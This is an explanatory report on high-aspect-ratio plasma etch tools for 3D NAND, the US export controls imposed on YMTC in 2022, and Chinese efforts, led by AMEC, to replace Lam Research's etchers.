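# High-Aspect-Ratio Etch Tools for 3D NAND and US Export Controls on YMTC

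## How 3D NAND is etched and who makes the tools

NAND flash is memory that keeps its data without power, and it is used in phones, solid-state drives and data centers. Manufacturers now build it as 3D NAND, which stacks the memory cells vertically in layers. The tallest chips have more than 400 layers. To turn the stack into working memory, a factory uses a plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch billions of holes through every chip. Each hole is about 100 nanometers wide and several micrometers deep. The process is called high-aspect-ratio (HAR) etch because the aspect ratio is a hole's depth divided by its width, and these holes are many tens of times deeper than they are wide.

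Very few companies make tools for the high-aspect-ratio etches used in 3D NAND. For years Lam Research of California supplied almost all the tools for the hardest of these etches, and Tokyo Electron of Japan is its main challenger. This makes the etcher a possible chokepoint, a product with so few suppliers that withholding it can stop or slow a buyer who has no substitute. US export rules tested this in late 2022 by cutting off Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese NAND maker. How much such a cutoff can achieve depends on what makes the etch hard and who else can do it.

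### Why the cells went vertical

A flash cell stores data as trapped electrons. For decades manufacturers raised capacity by printing smaller cells side by side, but smaller cells hold fewer electrons. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) explain in *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken?* that with fewer electrons to distinguish stored values, cells vary more and become unreliable, and that flat NAND reached this limit at three bits per cell. Manufacturers continued to raise capacity by stacking cells vertically. Patel, Xie and Wong calculate that after the first commercial 3D NAND in 2013, density rose about 30% a year and cost per bit fell about 21% a year. Yearly spending on NAND equipment stayed near $15 billion from 2018 to 2022.

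The savings come from working on many layers at once. Lithography prints the pattern of holes on top of the stack, and a single etch cuts it through a hundred layers or more. The hard part therefore moved from lithography to deposition, which lays down the films, and etch, which cuts through them. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors in October 2026 that etch and deposition become more important as all chip structures turn three-dimensional, according to a Korean trade paper report (박, 2026, *램리서치, D램 로드맵 우려 정면 반박…“3D 직행은 아주 좋은 일*). Lam sells both kinds of tool, but the history of NAND supports his view.

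### From bare wafer to memory string

The factory first deposits alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, each 20 to 30 nanometers thick. Each pair of films becomes one layer of cells, about 50 nanometers tall. The factory then covers the stack with a hard mask, a thick film of amorphous carbon. Lithography opens holes in the mask, and the rest of the mask shields the stack below.

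The factory next etches the channel hole. An electric field drives ions from a plasma straight down onto the wafer, while reactive neutral particles from the plasma settle on the exposed surface and weaken its chemical bonds. Together they remove far more material than either would alone. When the hole reaches the bottom, the factory coats its wall with oxide, then a nitride that traps electrons, then more oxide, and finally the polysilicon that carries the current. This forms a vertical string with one memory cell at every level.

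The stack still has no electrodes. A second deep etch cuts long trenches, called slits, that expose the sides of all the layers. The factory removes the nitride films through the slits and fills the gaps with metal, usually tungsten, to make the word lines that switch each layer of cells. It then etches the edge of the stack into a staircase, so that every word line sticks out a little past the one above, and cuts contact holes down to the steps.

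Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch* classifies slits, contacts and staircase connections as HAR etches, along with channel holes. The channel hole is the hardest to etch because its shape affects every cell along its length. Tae Won Kim, who heads etch products at Lam, told Semiconductor Engineering that a hole 100 nanometers wide and 10 micrometers deep can deviate from its intended profile by only 10 nanometers. He expresses that as less than 0.1% of the depth, but it is 10% of the width, which matters more to a memory cell.

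### What goes wrong in a deep hole

Etching slows as the hole gets deeper because fewer ions and neutrals reach the bottom as the aspect ratio rises. Engineers call this aspect-ratio-dependent etching. Harmeet Singh, the general manager of Lam's etch group, told Semiconductor Digest that the shortage of reactants at the bottom tends to turn the cylindrical hole into a cone. A slower etch also wears away more of the mask, which erodes for as long as the plasma is on. *State-of-the-art plasma etch process and technologies for high aspect ratio pattern*, by Tokyo Electron engineers Tomura, Honda and Kihara, treats this erosion as a limit on hole depth, since the mask has to outlast the etch.

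The etch can also distort the shape of the hole. Counterpoint Research's *Scaling to 1,000-Layer 3D NAND in the AI Era* (2024), a white paper that draws heavily on Lam's own data, describes polymer building up at the mouth of the hole, where it narrows the opening and can clog it. The hole may also bow outward partway down. It may twist or lose its roundness because ions scatter off the walls and the mask changes shape during the etch. Lam's simulations suggest that a distortion high in the hole carries over to the levels below, so better control early in the etch should help keep the lower part of the hole in shape.

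The older remedy is to speed up the ions so that they travel farther down before veering off course. Lam has raised ion energy by delivering power in very short, intense bursts while keeping the average power constant. Tokyo Electron tried using radio-frequency power for the deep etching and direct-current pulses for the finer work. TheElec, a Korean trade publication, noted that simply turning up the power can cause arcing in the chamber and make the machine larger than manufacturers want.

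Toolmakers can also change the etch chemistry. Conventional recipes use fluorocarbon gases, which etch the stack and leave a polymer film that protects the side walls but also causes the clogging. According to Tomura and colleagues, Tokyo Electron pulses the power to control the film's thickness and has also developed a process that combines etching with a separate step to coat the walls. Neither method gets enough reactant to the bottom of a very deep hole.

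### Why cold helps

A formula for the etch rate shows why more power brings diminishing returns. Lill, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Dry etching in the presence of physisorption of neutrals at lower temperatures*, a review written mostly by Lam scientists, give an expression that simplifies to

R = I / (1 + I/N)

Here I is the etch rate that the ions could sustain if neutrals were plentiful (ion energy times ion flux times the volume removed per unit of energy). N is the rate that the supply of neutrals could sustain (their flux times the chance that one sticks times the volume each removes). If I is 10 and N is 1 at the bottom of a deep hole, the etch rate is 0.91. Doubling I raises it by 5%, while doubling N raises it by 83%. Real reactors are less simple because ion energy also affects how much material each neutral removes, but deep holes are still short of neutrals.

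Cooling the surface raises N. At ordinary temperatures the etch depends on radicals, reactive fragments that bond chemically to the surface, but the plasma contains only a tenth to a hundredth as many radicals as unbroken gas molecules. Those molecules mostly bounce off a warm surface but stick to a cold one by weak physical attraction (physisorption), and the next ion to land nearby supplies the energy for them to react. The rate at which they escape falls exponentially as the surface cools. By the formula that Lill and colleagues use, a molecule held by 0.3 electronvolts stays roughly a hundred times as long at −60 °C as at 27 °C.

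Physisorbed molecules can also move along the wall toward the bottom, which the review offers as one possible reason that cold etching slows down less with depth. Etch by-products stick to the cold walls and help protect them, so the recipe needs less of the polymer that clogs the opening. If the wafer gets too cold, however, the gas condenses, and the useful temperature range depends on the gas.

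Tokyo Electron's engineers describe much the same mechanism, which somewhat eases concern about who wrote the review. Their process uses hydrogen fluoride, a light molecule that moves easily down a narrow hole, and a little phosphorus trifluoride to speed its reaction with the oxide. Lam has not disclosed its current gases. "Cryogenic" is used loosely for etching at any temperature below 0 °C. The US Congress debated in 2026 whether China should be able to buy cryogenic etch tools.

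### Decks and the arithmetic of depth

A chipmaker can also avoid the deepest holes by building and etching part of the stack, called a deck, and then building and etching the next deck on top. The figures in the table are based on an assumed thickness of 50 nanometers per layer and a hole width of 100 nanometers.

| Stack | Layers per etch | Depth of each etch | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 layers, one deck | 128 | 6.4 micrometers | 64:1 |
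| 232 layers, one deck | 232 | 11.6 micrometers | 116:1 |
| 232 layers, two decks | 116 | 5.8 micrometers | 58:1 |
| 430 layers, three decks | about 143 | 7.2 micrometers | 72:1 |

In 2023 Patel and colleagues put the practical depth limit of a single etch at 6 to 7 micrometers. The first and third rows fall within that limit, and the second far exceeds it. The record for most word lines in one deck is consistent with the limit. Samsung's 133-layer chip held that record when *3D NAND*, from the chip-teardown firm TechInsights, compared it with its 128-layer predecessor. Thinner layers reduce the aspect ratio somewhat. At the 40 nanometers per layer that Semiconductor Engineering gives for existing devices, etching 232 layers at once would mean a ratio of about 93:1. Thinning the layers much further lets charge leak between neighboring cells.

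Each added deck raises costs because the factory must repeat the film deposition, the mask and the long etch. It also adds a joint where the upper holes can be misaligned with those below. However, TechInsights' *SK hynix 321-Layer 4D NAND* observed that the shallower holes of a three-deck design let the memory films coat the walls more evenly, which improves yield. SK hynix went on to sell that chip. A later teardown, TechInsights' *SK hynix H25GTD0 321-Layer (V9) 1 Tb TLC 3D NAND Process Flow*, found 346 gates in it, of which 321 are active word lines, so the layer count depends on whether one counts all the gates or only the active word lines.

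Better etchers were supposed to reduce the number of decks. Tom's Hardware's *Chipmaking to go subzero* expected Tokyo Electron's low-temperature etcher to make 400 layers possible in one or two decks. Samsung's V10, its first generation past 400 layers, uses three, as confirmed in Samsung's *[FMS 2026 3D & NAND Innovation Award] V10 BV-NAND*. V10 has been slow to spread. 장 (2026), in *400단 낸드 넘어선 삼성전자…'온디바이스 AI' 정조준*, cites an industry source who put capacity in December 2026 at only 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month, and attributes the low yield to the introduction of several new processes at once. The third deck lengthens production, but it is not the only cause, because Samsung also began making the memory and its control circuits on separate wafers and bonding them together.

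The trade-off between etch depth and the number of decks matters for export controls because a chipmaker with second-rate etchers can still reach a high layer count by adding decks. Doing so takes more time and equipment and lowers yield.

### Lam's monopoly and its challenger

In 2023, Yole Group's news report *Tokyo Electron takes aim at NAND etching leader Lam Research* put Lam's share of the market for channel-hole etching equipment at 100%. Lam's lead was smaller across etchers of all kinds, where an analyst in the same report gave it about half the market and Tokyo Electron about a quarter.

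That June, Tokyo Electron announced a technology that could get it into the market for etching memory channel holes. TechPowerUp's *Tokyo Electron Develops Memory Channel Hole Etching for 400+ Layer 3D NAND* reported the company's claim that it could etch a hole 10 micrometers deep in 33 minutes, or about six layers a minute. The company forecast that sales of channel-hole etchers would grow from $500 million in 2023 to $2 billion in 2027, and its president expected customers to adopt the technology within two to three years. One securities analyst thought it had a good chance of taking the entire market.

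Tokyo Electron also presented this as the first etching of such insulating films at cryogenic temperatures. Lam Research says it brought cold HAR etching into volume production earlier, in 2019, and Lill and colleagues were already describing the move into production in February 2023. In July 2024 Lam introduced Cryo 3.0, the third generation of its process. The machine cools to −60 °C and etches channels up to 10 micrometers deep, 2.5 times as fast as conventional tools. Tokyo Electron claims the same speedup for its own machine. Both companies compare their machines with older equipment, so the figures don't show which of the two is better.

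Lam has a clear lead in factory use. By mid-2024 it had more than 7,500 high-aspect-ratio (HAR) etch chambers in production, nearly 1,000 of them cryogenic, and its cryogenic tools had etched over five million wafers. In *Lam Research ramps up ultra-low temperature etching…*, Chiang and Hsiao reported stable mass production of Cryo 3.0 in autumn 2025. The industry association SEMI (2025) gave Lam an award for the technology that October and called it production-proven. Neither source named the customers.

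SK hynix and Samsung were testing Tokyo Electron's equipment as prospective customers. SK hynix sent trial wafers to Japan, and Samsung brought in a demonstration machine. TrendForce's *The Race to 400-Layer NAND* (2026) relayed in June 2026 that Samsung would probably use cryogenic etching for V10 and was in the last stage of choosing suppliers, which it did not name. The most telling evidence comes from ENVALITH's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report* (2026), which Tokyo Electron commissioned and where it had little reason to understate its own sales. In the report, the company's head of investor relations discussed a step where it had previously held a 0% share, and a cryogenic tool due for introduction from 2026.

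Lam had a monopoly on etching channel holes up to 2025, though Tokyo Electron was a credible second supplier whose sales were due to begin in 2026. "Near-duopoly" better describes HAR etch as a whole. Semiconductor Engineering names the two companies as the dominant makers of cryogenic etchers for volume production, and Tokyo Electron also sells tools for other memory etching. TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Reportedly Raises FY26 CapEx 48% to Record High* (2026) reported that the company's sales for etching the connections in DRAM, a computer's working memory, were worth tens of billions of yen in a single year, with a cumulative target of 500 billion yen by fiscal 2030. Settling whether the term fits would require market shares for HAR etch alone, because the half and the quarter cited above also cover shallow etches. Even a supplier with no sales yet matters for export controls, because it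 can weaken a ban if its government lets it sell.

### What holds newcomers back

Tokyo Electron's slow entry is the best measure of the barrier to entry. Tokyo Electron is the world's second-largest etch company, and TheElec described Samsung engineers as delighted with its etcher after years of sending test wafers to Japan. TheElec expected V10, the chip meant to use the machine, in about 2025, but initial production began in the second half of 2026. Smaller firms such as APTC of Korea, which has been developing a similar machine, and AMEC of China have farther to go.

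Much of the difficulty is in finding the right recipe. An etcher has more than 30 settings, including temperature, gas flows and power, and the best combination depends on the customer's films, mask and hole pattern. Lam has worked out these recipes with memory makers for seven generations of NAND, and it trains its process models on years of machine data and customer feedback. Rivals can buy the same pumps and power supplies, but they would still lack Lam's data and experience.

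Machine learning may shrink this advantage. Recipe development can take hundreds of wafers, but engineers at the Taiwanese memory maker Macronix fine-tuned a pretrained model on data from 25 wafers and used it to set 33 recipe parameters at once. The new recipe reduced distortion of the holes and removed an instability in the finished cells. However, the engineers were improving an existing process, which is easier than bringing up an unproven machine.

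A chipmaker has good reason to keep a working recipe, because changing it means proving the step again on live production. The industry calls the qualified combination of tool and recipe the process of record. This lock-in favors whichever supplier qualified first, and ENVALITH lists it among Tokyo Electron's strengths in memory capacitors and in the connections of stacked DRAM. Lam's installed base strengthens the lock-in, because customers can upgrade chambers they already own. Customers also can't count on Tokyo Electron, the challenger, to undercut Lam, since it told ENVALITH that it prices every new product to earn more than its existing ones.

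Etchers also need parts and service for as long as they run, so a factory that loses its supplier will struggle to maintain its existing machines as well as to buy new ones. Lam's hold on parts and service looks weaker. *IP 장벽 세운 글로벌 장비, 韓 부품과 특허전* (박, 2026) describes a growing trade in which Korean parts makers sell directly to chipmakers. Lam has sued one of them, BCnC, over the design of its edge rings, which surround the wafer inside the chamber, and in August 2026 a Seoul court was about to give its first ruling.

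## The October 2022 rule and YMTC's Entity List designation

By 2022 YMTC had nearly caught up with the leading NAND makers, using American tools. In 2018 the state-owned company, based in Wuhan, could make only 32-layer chips, while foreign rivals were selling chips with 92 or 96 layers. Two years later it could mass-produce 128-layer chips. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up may* (2022) estimated that the chip YMTC released in the third quarter of 2022 had 232 layers, which matched the major manufacturers at least in layer count.

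YMTC was still small. Reuters' *US considers crackdown on memory chip makers in China* (2022) cited an estimate from the consultancy Yole that YMTC made about 5% of the world's NAND, almost double its share a year earlier. The two US producers, Western Digital and Micron, had about 13% and 11%. A June 2021 White House report had already described YMTC's expansion and low prices as a direct threat to both companies, and estimated its state subsidies at about $24 billion.

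YMTC was also close to winning Apple as a customer. *Apple freezes plans to use China's YMTC chips* (2022), a Nikkei story carried by Inquirer, reported that Apple planned to put YMTC's memory in iPhones sold in China, possibly that year, and was considering buying from YMTC up to 40% of the flash chips for all iPhones. Cao, a reporter in Shanghai, wrote that YMTC's 128-layer chip had completed Apple's months-long verification.

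All of this depended on US suppliers. Reuters named Lam Research and Applied Materials, another Californian toolmaker, as the main sources of tools for NAND above 128 layers. The toolmakers' engineers worked inside YMTC's plant. US personnel also held important posts at YMTC, among them Simon Yang, who was chief executive from 2016 until just before the new rule.

### How the rule reached a NAND plant

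The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, released the rule on October 7, 2022. The rule targeted chip plants mainly through an end-use control, which requires a license based on how an item will be used, regardless of what the item is. Exporters needed a license to send any item subject to US export rules to a Chinese facility if they knew that the item would be used to develop or produce chips there and that the facility made NAND with 128 layers or more. The rule set similar thresholds for logic chips and DRAM.

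The control applied to everything a facility made, so if a plant ran a 128-layer line, exporters also needed a license to supply the 64-layer line beside it. An exporter who did not know what a plant made still needed a license to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology. BIS also allowed no license exceptions, so exporters could not use the usual exception for replacement parts to supply existing machines.

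The rule also closed off ways around the control by requiring US persons to get a license to ship foreign-made items to such a plant, arrange the shipment or service the items. US persons included citizens, permanent residents, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* described this as a ban on employing American citizens without a license. The rule restricted particular activities, not employment itself, but an American engineer who maintained tools at YMTC would have been doing one of the restricted activities.

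BIS also required a license for any US item that would help a Chinese company develop or produce chipmaking equipment, including plasma etchers. A Chinese firm such as AMEC could therefore no longer freely buy American parts for etchers that might replace Lam's.

BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule*, Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary for export administration, said that reviewers would consider whether a foreign supplier could provide the same item. Plants in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or an allied country got case-by-case review instead. Reuters reported that China made more than 23% of the world's NAND in 2022, and YMTC accounted for only about 5 of those percentage points. Most of the rest came from foreign-owned plants, so the exception mattered a great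 deal for NAND. One of these plants, which Intel was selling to SK hynix, already made 144-layer chips. It met the same threshold as YMTC but did not face a presumption of denial.

The rule left one large gap, for chipmaking tools made abroad. A foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. BIS created new ones that October for advanced chips and supercomputers, but Kendler described none for chipmaking tools. An etcher that Tokyo Electron built in Japan, and that non-Americans sold and serviced, therefore generally stayed outside the October rule. This gap did little to help YMTC etch channel holes in 2022, because Tokyo Electron had no sales in that market.

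### Etchers caught by their use

The rule added one new equipment entry, 3B090, to the US control list, and the tools in it required a license for export to any buyer in China. The entry covers eleven deposition tools, most of them for metals such as cobalt and tungsten, and no etchers. It mentions aspect ratio only once, for a machine that fills narrow structures with a ratio above 5:1. Channel holes in 3D NAND have ratios above 50:1.

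An older entry, 3B991, covers plasma etchers and identifies them by features such as low chamber pressure and automatic wafer handling. It does not distinguish HAR etchers from those that make shallow cuts. The entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which at the time required a license for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea but not to China. Under the October rule, Lam could therefore sell a channel-hole etcher to a Chinese plant without a license if it knew the plant made only 96-layer NAND, but it needed a license to sell the same machine to YMTC's 128-layer plant.

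There is little evidence that officials had etching in particular in mind when they wrote the rule, though it is plausible that dependence on etch tools shaped it. Lam was dominant in channel-hole etching, and two months before the rule, Reuters' sources had described a plan to stop Chinese NAND by withholding American equipment. Kendler said that the newly listed tools were ones made only in the United States. Going by Yole's market figures, Lam's channel-hole etchers would have met that test, but BIS did not list them. It may have seen no need to, since the end-use control already covered every tool in the plant.

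The form of the threshold is better evidence of whether BIS wrote the rule around etch. BIS counted layers, but a chipmaker that adds decks can reach the same count with shallower holes. A rule written around etch would more naturally have limited hole depth or aspect ratio. Officials clearly saw American equipment as a way to pressure Chinese memory makers, but neither the rule's preamble nor Kendler's briefing singles out etch as the reason.

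Officials also did not explain why they chose 128 layers as the threshold. The plan that Reuters described in August covered NAND with *more than* 128 layers, while the final rule covered 128 *or more*. The change mattered a great deal to YMTC because the earlier wording would have let it keep buying tools for the 128-layer chip it was already mass-producing. Even the August plan looked severe to Walt Coon, a memory analyst at Yole, who told Reuters that he could not see a path forward for YMTC if it were stuck at 128 layers. TrendForce expected the company to struggle under the final rule both to make its 232-layer chip and to expand 128-layer output.

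Analysts therefore read the threshold as a way to freeze YMTC at or below its current generation. Kendler came closest to confirming this when she explained the general policy. She said the United States would now try to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced logic and memory, instead of settling for staying some distance ahead of its competitors.

### Whether NAND warranted control

Companies had asked BIS why it chose to restrict advanced logic, NAND and DRAM. Kendler replied that these chips have the most national security applications and can support human rights abuses. She gave examples for advanced logic chips, including AI for military decisions and logistics, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming, but none for NAND.

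BIS made a somewhat better case in the rule's preamble, arguing that advanced chips offer greater storage as well as faster processing, and that modeling nuclear explosions and missile flights involves large volumes of data. It also pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which seeks to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry and so makes it harder to tell where a product will end up. By this argument, a memory chip can be a security concern even if it was not designed specifically for military use.

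Others made an economic case for the plan, which Reuters reported was partly meant to protect Micron and Western Digital. When BIS blacklisted YMTC that December, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called the company an immediate threat to national security. He wanted to deny it "even an inch of a military or economic advantage" (Moon, 2022, *Biden administration blacklists dozens of Chinese companies, including chipmaker YMTC*).

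Export control experts told Reuters that the plan would be the first US attempt to use export controls against Chinese production of memory chips that have no specialized military applications. NAND also matters less to AI than the rule's other targets, logic chips and DRAM, because it is not directly involved in the calculations. A data center that cannot get the newest NAND can store the same files on a larger number of older chips, which take up more space and use more power.

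Another weakness is that the rule restricted making advanced NAND in China but put no similar limit on selling it there. A Chinese laboratory could still buy storage from Samsung or Micron, so the control could hold back YMTC but do little to deprive the Chinese military of storage. The wish to contain a subsidized competitor and preserve an American lead explains the choice of NAND better than any military use that officials named.

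### From the Unverified List to the Entity List

BIS added YMTC and other organizations, more than 30 in all, to its Unverified List on the day it released the rule. The list is for companies whose good faith BIS has not been able to confirm, usually because it could not complete a check on how they use American goods, and it restricts what they can buy. BIS also adopted a policy under which it could move a company to the Entity List if a government persistently blocked such checks. Organizations on the Entity List cannot receive US-controlled goods without a license.

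The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved YMTC to the Entity List on December 16. *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) cites information that YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and the Chinese firm Hefei Core Storage Electronic presented "a risk of diversion" to companies already on the list, including the telecoms company Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. It also states that the listing had nothing to do with a blocked check.

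This falls short of a finding that YMTC had supplied either company. The Commerce Department had been investigating since at least that summer whether YMTC broke export rules by selling chips to Huawei, but the notice announced no violation. BIS did not need to find one, since it may list a company that poses a significant risk of *becoming* involved in activities contrary to US interests. BIS accused 30 of the 36 organizations it listed that day of acquiring American goods for China's military modernization, but YMTC was not among them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) put YMTC in a separate group of four and described the risk as the diversion of items that these companies produced.

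The listing added little for the 128-layer plant, because the October rule already required a license, with a presumption of denial, for any US item used to make chips there. But the listing applied to the whole company, so YMTC's suppliers now needed a license for every item subject to US export rules, regardless of its use or which site would receive it. This prevented YMTC from avoiding the license requirement by building a separate plant for chips below 128 layers, or exporters from avoiding it by claiming not to know what a site produced.

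The listing still did not restrict most foreign-made tools. In the same announcement, BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to 21 AI chip organizations, but not to YMTC. The Japanese government could decide whether Japan would keep supplying YMTC, until the US revisited the question in a December 2024 rule.

### The first effects

American toolmakers reacted within days of the October rule. Bloomberg reported that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, which makes inspection equipment, were pulling staff out of YMTC or preparing to. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that KLA and Lam were withdrawing dozens of support staff and had paused upgrades to the machines. It was unclear at first whether the suppliers were responding to the rule or to the Unverified List. YMTC also let several core employees with US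 citizenship resign to avoid breaking the rule. One of Bloomberg's sources expected stockpiled components to keep some production lines going.

On Lam's next call with investors, Tim Archer said that the company had stopped shipments and support as required and would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023 because of the restrictions (MarketBeat, *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). That is roughly 10 to 12% of Lam's annual revenue at the time. The figure includes new machines, spare parts and service for all the affected Chinese customers, so YMTC's share must be smaller, and Lam did not separate etch from deposition. It also includes some growth that Lam had expected in 2023, so it is an estimate of lost sales rather than of a decline from 2022.

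Lam expected to rework machines meant for the blocked customers and sell them elsewhere, and it forecast nearly unchanged revenue for the following quarter. Its finance chief, Doug Bettinger, blamed an expected dip in profit margins mainly on the loss of "some very profitable customers" in China. According to S&P Global, Applied Materials estimated that the rules would cut its sales by about $400 million in the quarter ending that October.

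YMTC had no such alternatives. In *Tech war*, Pan cited an industry source who said that the company had canceled up to 70% of its orders from Naura, a Chinese maker of etching, cleaning and deposition tools. The cancellations suggest that Chinese tools could not fill the gap. A production line needs every step to work, so YMTC had little reason to buy tools for some steps if it could not equip the others. YMTC was also reportedly delaying a second plant in Wuhan (Fortune, 2023).

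Layoffs followed in January 2023. Cao and Pan, in *Top Chinese memory chip maker YMTC said to be laying off*, reported cuts of up to 10% of a workforce of nearly 6,000. Caixin's *Yangtze Memory Kicks Terminated Workers Out of Apartments* (2023) gave a range of 5 to 10% but put the workforce at more than 10,000. Across these estimates, anywhere from about 300 to more than 1,000 people may have lost their jobs. An engineer quoted by Communications Today said the company had also stopped hiring graduate students.

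YMTC would probably have cut back somewhat even without the export controls, because memory prices and demand were falling everywhere. Samsung's operating profit fell 69% in the last quarter of 2022, and Lam expected worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment to drop by more than 20% in 2023, with memory accounting for much of the decline. The departure of the toolmakers' staff and the loss of Apple, which had reportedly put its plans on hold by October 17, are much easier to attribute to Washington.

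TrendForce's forecasts give a rough idea of the controls' additional effect on YMTC. It first expected YMTC's output, measured in bits, to grow 60% in 2023, and later cut the forecast to 18%. After the Entity List decision, TrendForce's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022) predicted a 7% decline. It reasoned that without parts and technical support, YMTC would find it extremely hard to improve yields on its 128- and 232-layer chips, while rivals would move past 200 layers and undercut it on cost. Computer makers outside China had also stopped testing its drives, which would confine it to the Chinese market.

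TrendForce concluded that YMTC might have to leave 3D NAND by 2024 unless it got off the Entity List. It suggested that the company could return to 2D NAND or make logic chips with older technology, though American tools for either would now also have needed a license. TrendForce assumed that YMTC could neither keep its American machines running nor replace them. YMTC stayed in the market and later recovered.

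## How YMTC and AMEC have tried to replace the foreign etchers

According to Counterpoint figures in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review*, YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 5% in 2022. That placed it third, behind Samsung with 25% and SK hynix with 22%. YMTC was mass-producing a 267-layer chip and developing chips with more than 300 layers.

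YMTC appears to have made most of its output so far by keeping its old Lam etchers running. Chinese tools may replace Lam's in the factories YMTC is now equipping, where its main Chinese etch supplier is Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) of Shanghai.

### AMEC's etchers, model by model

AMEC was selling etchers long before the export controls. The ones that could cut channel holes are its dielectric etchers, which drive high-energy ions into hard insulating films. The company launched its second-generation etcher, the Primo AD-RIE, in July 2011 for chips at 22 nanometers and below (AMEC's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. Launches Second-Generation Etch Tool* (2011)). The Primo HD-RIE, designed for deep contact holes, followed in 2015. The HD-RIE qualified for flash production about a decade ago, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50%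 local tooling threshold*.

By mid-2024 AMEC's range also included the Primo UD-RIE, shown in a product map in *中微公司（688012）* (吴, 2024). AMEC's earlier machine for ultra-high aspect ratios, evidently the UD-RIE, has a stated ratio of 60:1. In September 2026 the company introduced the Primo XD-RIE, for ratios of 70:1 to 90:1 (TrendForce, *China's Chip Tool Push*, 2026). The new machine etches at low temperature and holds the wafer on a chuck made to withstand the cold (Electronics For You, *Six Semiconductor Tools Target Advanced Chipmaking*). AMEC therefore seems to be following Lam and Tokyo Electron into low-temperature etching.

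| Model | Date | Stated use or aspect ratio | Memory type | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primo AD-RIE | Launched 2011 | Critical etches at 22 nanometers and below | Not specified | Volume production |
| Primo HD-RIE | Launched 2015 | Deep contact holes | Flash | Volume production |
| Primo UD-RIE | On sale by mid-2024 | 60:1 | Not specified | Shipments rising |
| Primo HD-RIEe | On sale by 2025 | High precision and selectivity | Not specified | Shipments rising |
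| Primo XD-RIE | Launched September 2026 | 70:1 to 90:1 | 3D NAND and DRAM | Announced |

*业绩稳定，产品线不断丰富* (杨, 徐 and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages of the four older models in its digest of AMEC's 2025 results. AMEC takes each new machine through alpha and beta versions before volume production, but the reports of the XD-RIE launch don't include the machine's stage or a customer's name.

AMEC says its machines perform several key etches in the large-scale production of advanced memory, but does not separate NAND from DRAM. DRAM makers also etch deep holes, for the capacitors that store data. TrendForce's *China’s AMEC Reportedly Saw Plasma Etching Grow at 50% CAGR* (2025) relayed a report that AMEC's HAR etchers were shipping in volume to advanced Chinese memory plants. Those machines could be etching DRAM capacitor holes, NAND contacts or slits, and the report does not establish that any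 etch channel holes. AMEC's cryogenic etcher, the Nanova LUX-Cryo, is also in volume production, but it belongs to a family that uses low-energy ions on softer or thinner materials.

### What an aspect ratio leaves out

AMEC's annual report summary (中微公司, 2026) lists nine measures on which etching has to improve, including aspect ratio, speed, uniformity, selectivity (how much faster the plasma removes the target film than the mask), damage to sensitive devices and contamination by particles. A machine can reach an aspect ratio of 90:1 in a demonstration and still do badly on any of the other measures. *Precision from the Bottom Up*, by the toolmaker Applied Materials, warns that even small variations in the depth, side walls or bottom of a high-aspect-ratio feature can lead to leakage and failed chips.

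An aspect ratio doesn't give the depth of a hole either, unless the width is known. At 90:1, a hole 100 nanometers wide is 9 micrometers deep, but one 50 nanometers wide is 4.5 micrometers deep.

Etch speed determines how many machines a factory has to buy. A plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month and etches channel holes in two decks would perform 200,000 etches a month. At 33 minutes each, the time Tokyo Electron claimed for a 10-micrometer hole, it would need about 153 chambers running day and night. At 66 minutes, it would need about 306, along with the floor space, power and parts to run them. Lam and Tokyo Electron have published claims about speed and depth. The launch reports for the XD-RIE give neither, so they can't be used to compare it with the foreign machines.

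### How YMTC kept adding layers

Tom's Hardware reported that YMTC built its first two factories largely with Western equipment bought before the 2022 cutoff. Chinese tools make up only about 20% of the equipment there (임, 2026, *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격*). Both factories were running at 98% of capacity in early 2026. TrendForce was therefore wrong to assume in 2022 that YMTC could not keep its American machines working, though it is unclear how YMTC has serviced them.

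The old tools may not account for all the growth. DigiTimes expected YMTC to reach 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, and Reuters put the two factories at 200,000 in April 2026. If the two figures are comparable, YMTC's capacity grew by more than half long after the cutoff. It could have equipped the extra lines with stockpiled tools, or with tools from Chinese suppliers or foreign suppliers outside US control.

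YMTC also divides its stacks into decks, which keeps each hole shallower. The chip it began mass-producing in early 2025 has 294 layers, 232 of them active, in two decks of 150 and 144 layers (Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions*). Counterpoint's figure of 267 layers refers to the same chip architecture, so it may come from counting the same stack differently.

If the layers are 40 to 50 nanometers thick and the holes 100 nanometers wide, the taller deck needs a ratio of 60:1 to 75:1. A single etch through all 294 layers would need 118:1 to 147:1. AMEC's 60:1 machine could etch the taller deck only if the layers were 40 nanometers thick, while the XD-RIE would, on paper, cover the taller deck's whole range. Tom's Hardware expects YMTC's next generation, with more than 300 layers, to need three decks. A 330-layer chip with three decks would need 44:1 to 55:1,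 which is within the stated limit of a machine AMEC already ships. Adding decks did not exempt YMTC from the US rule, which counts the layers in the whole chip.

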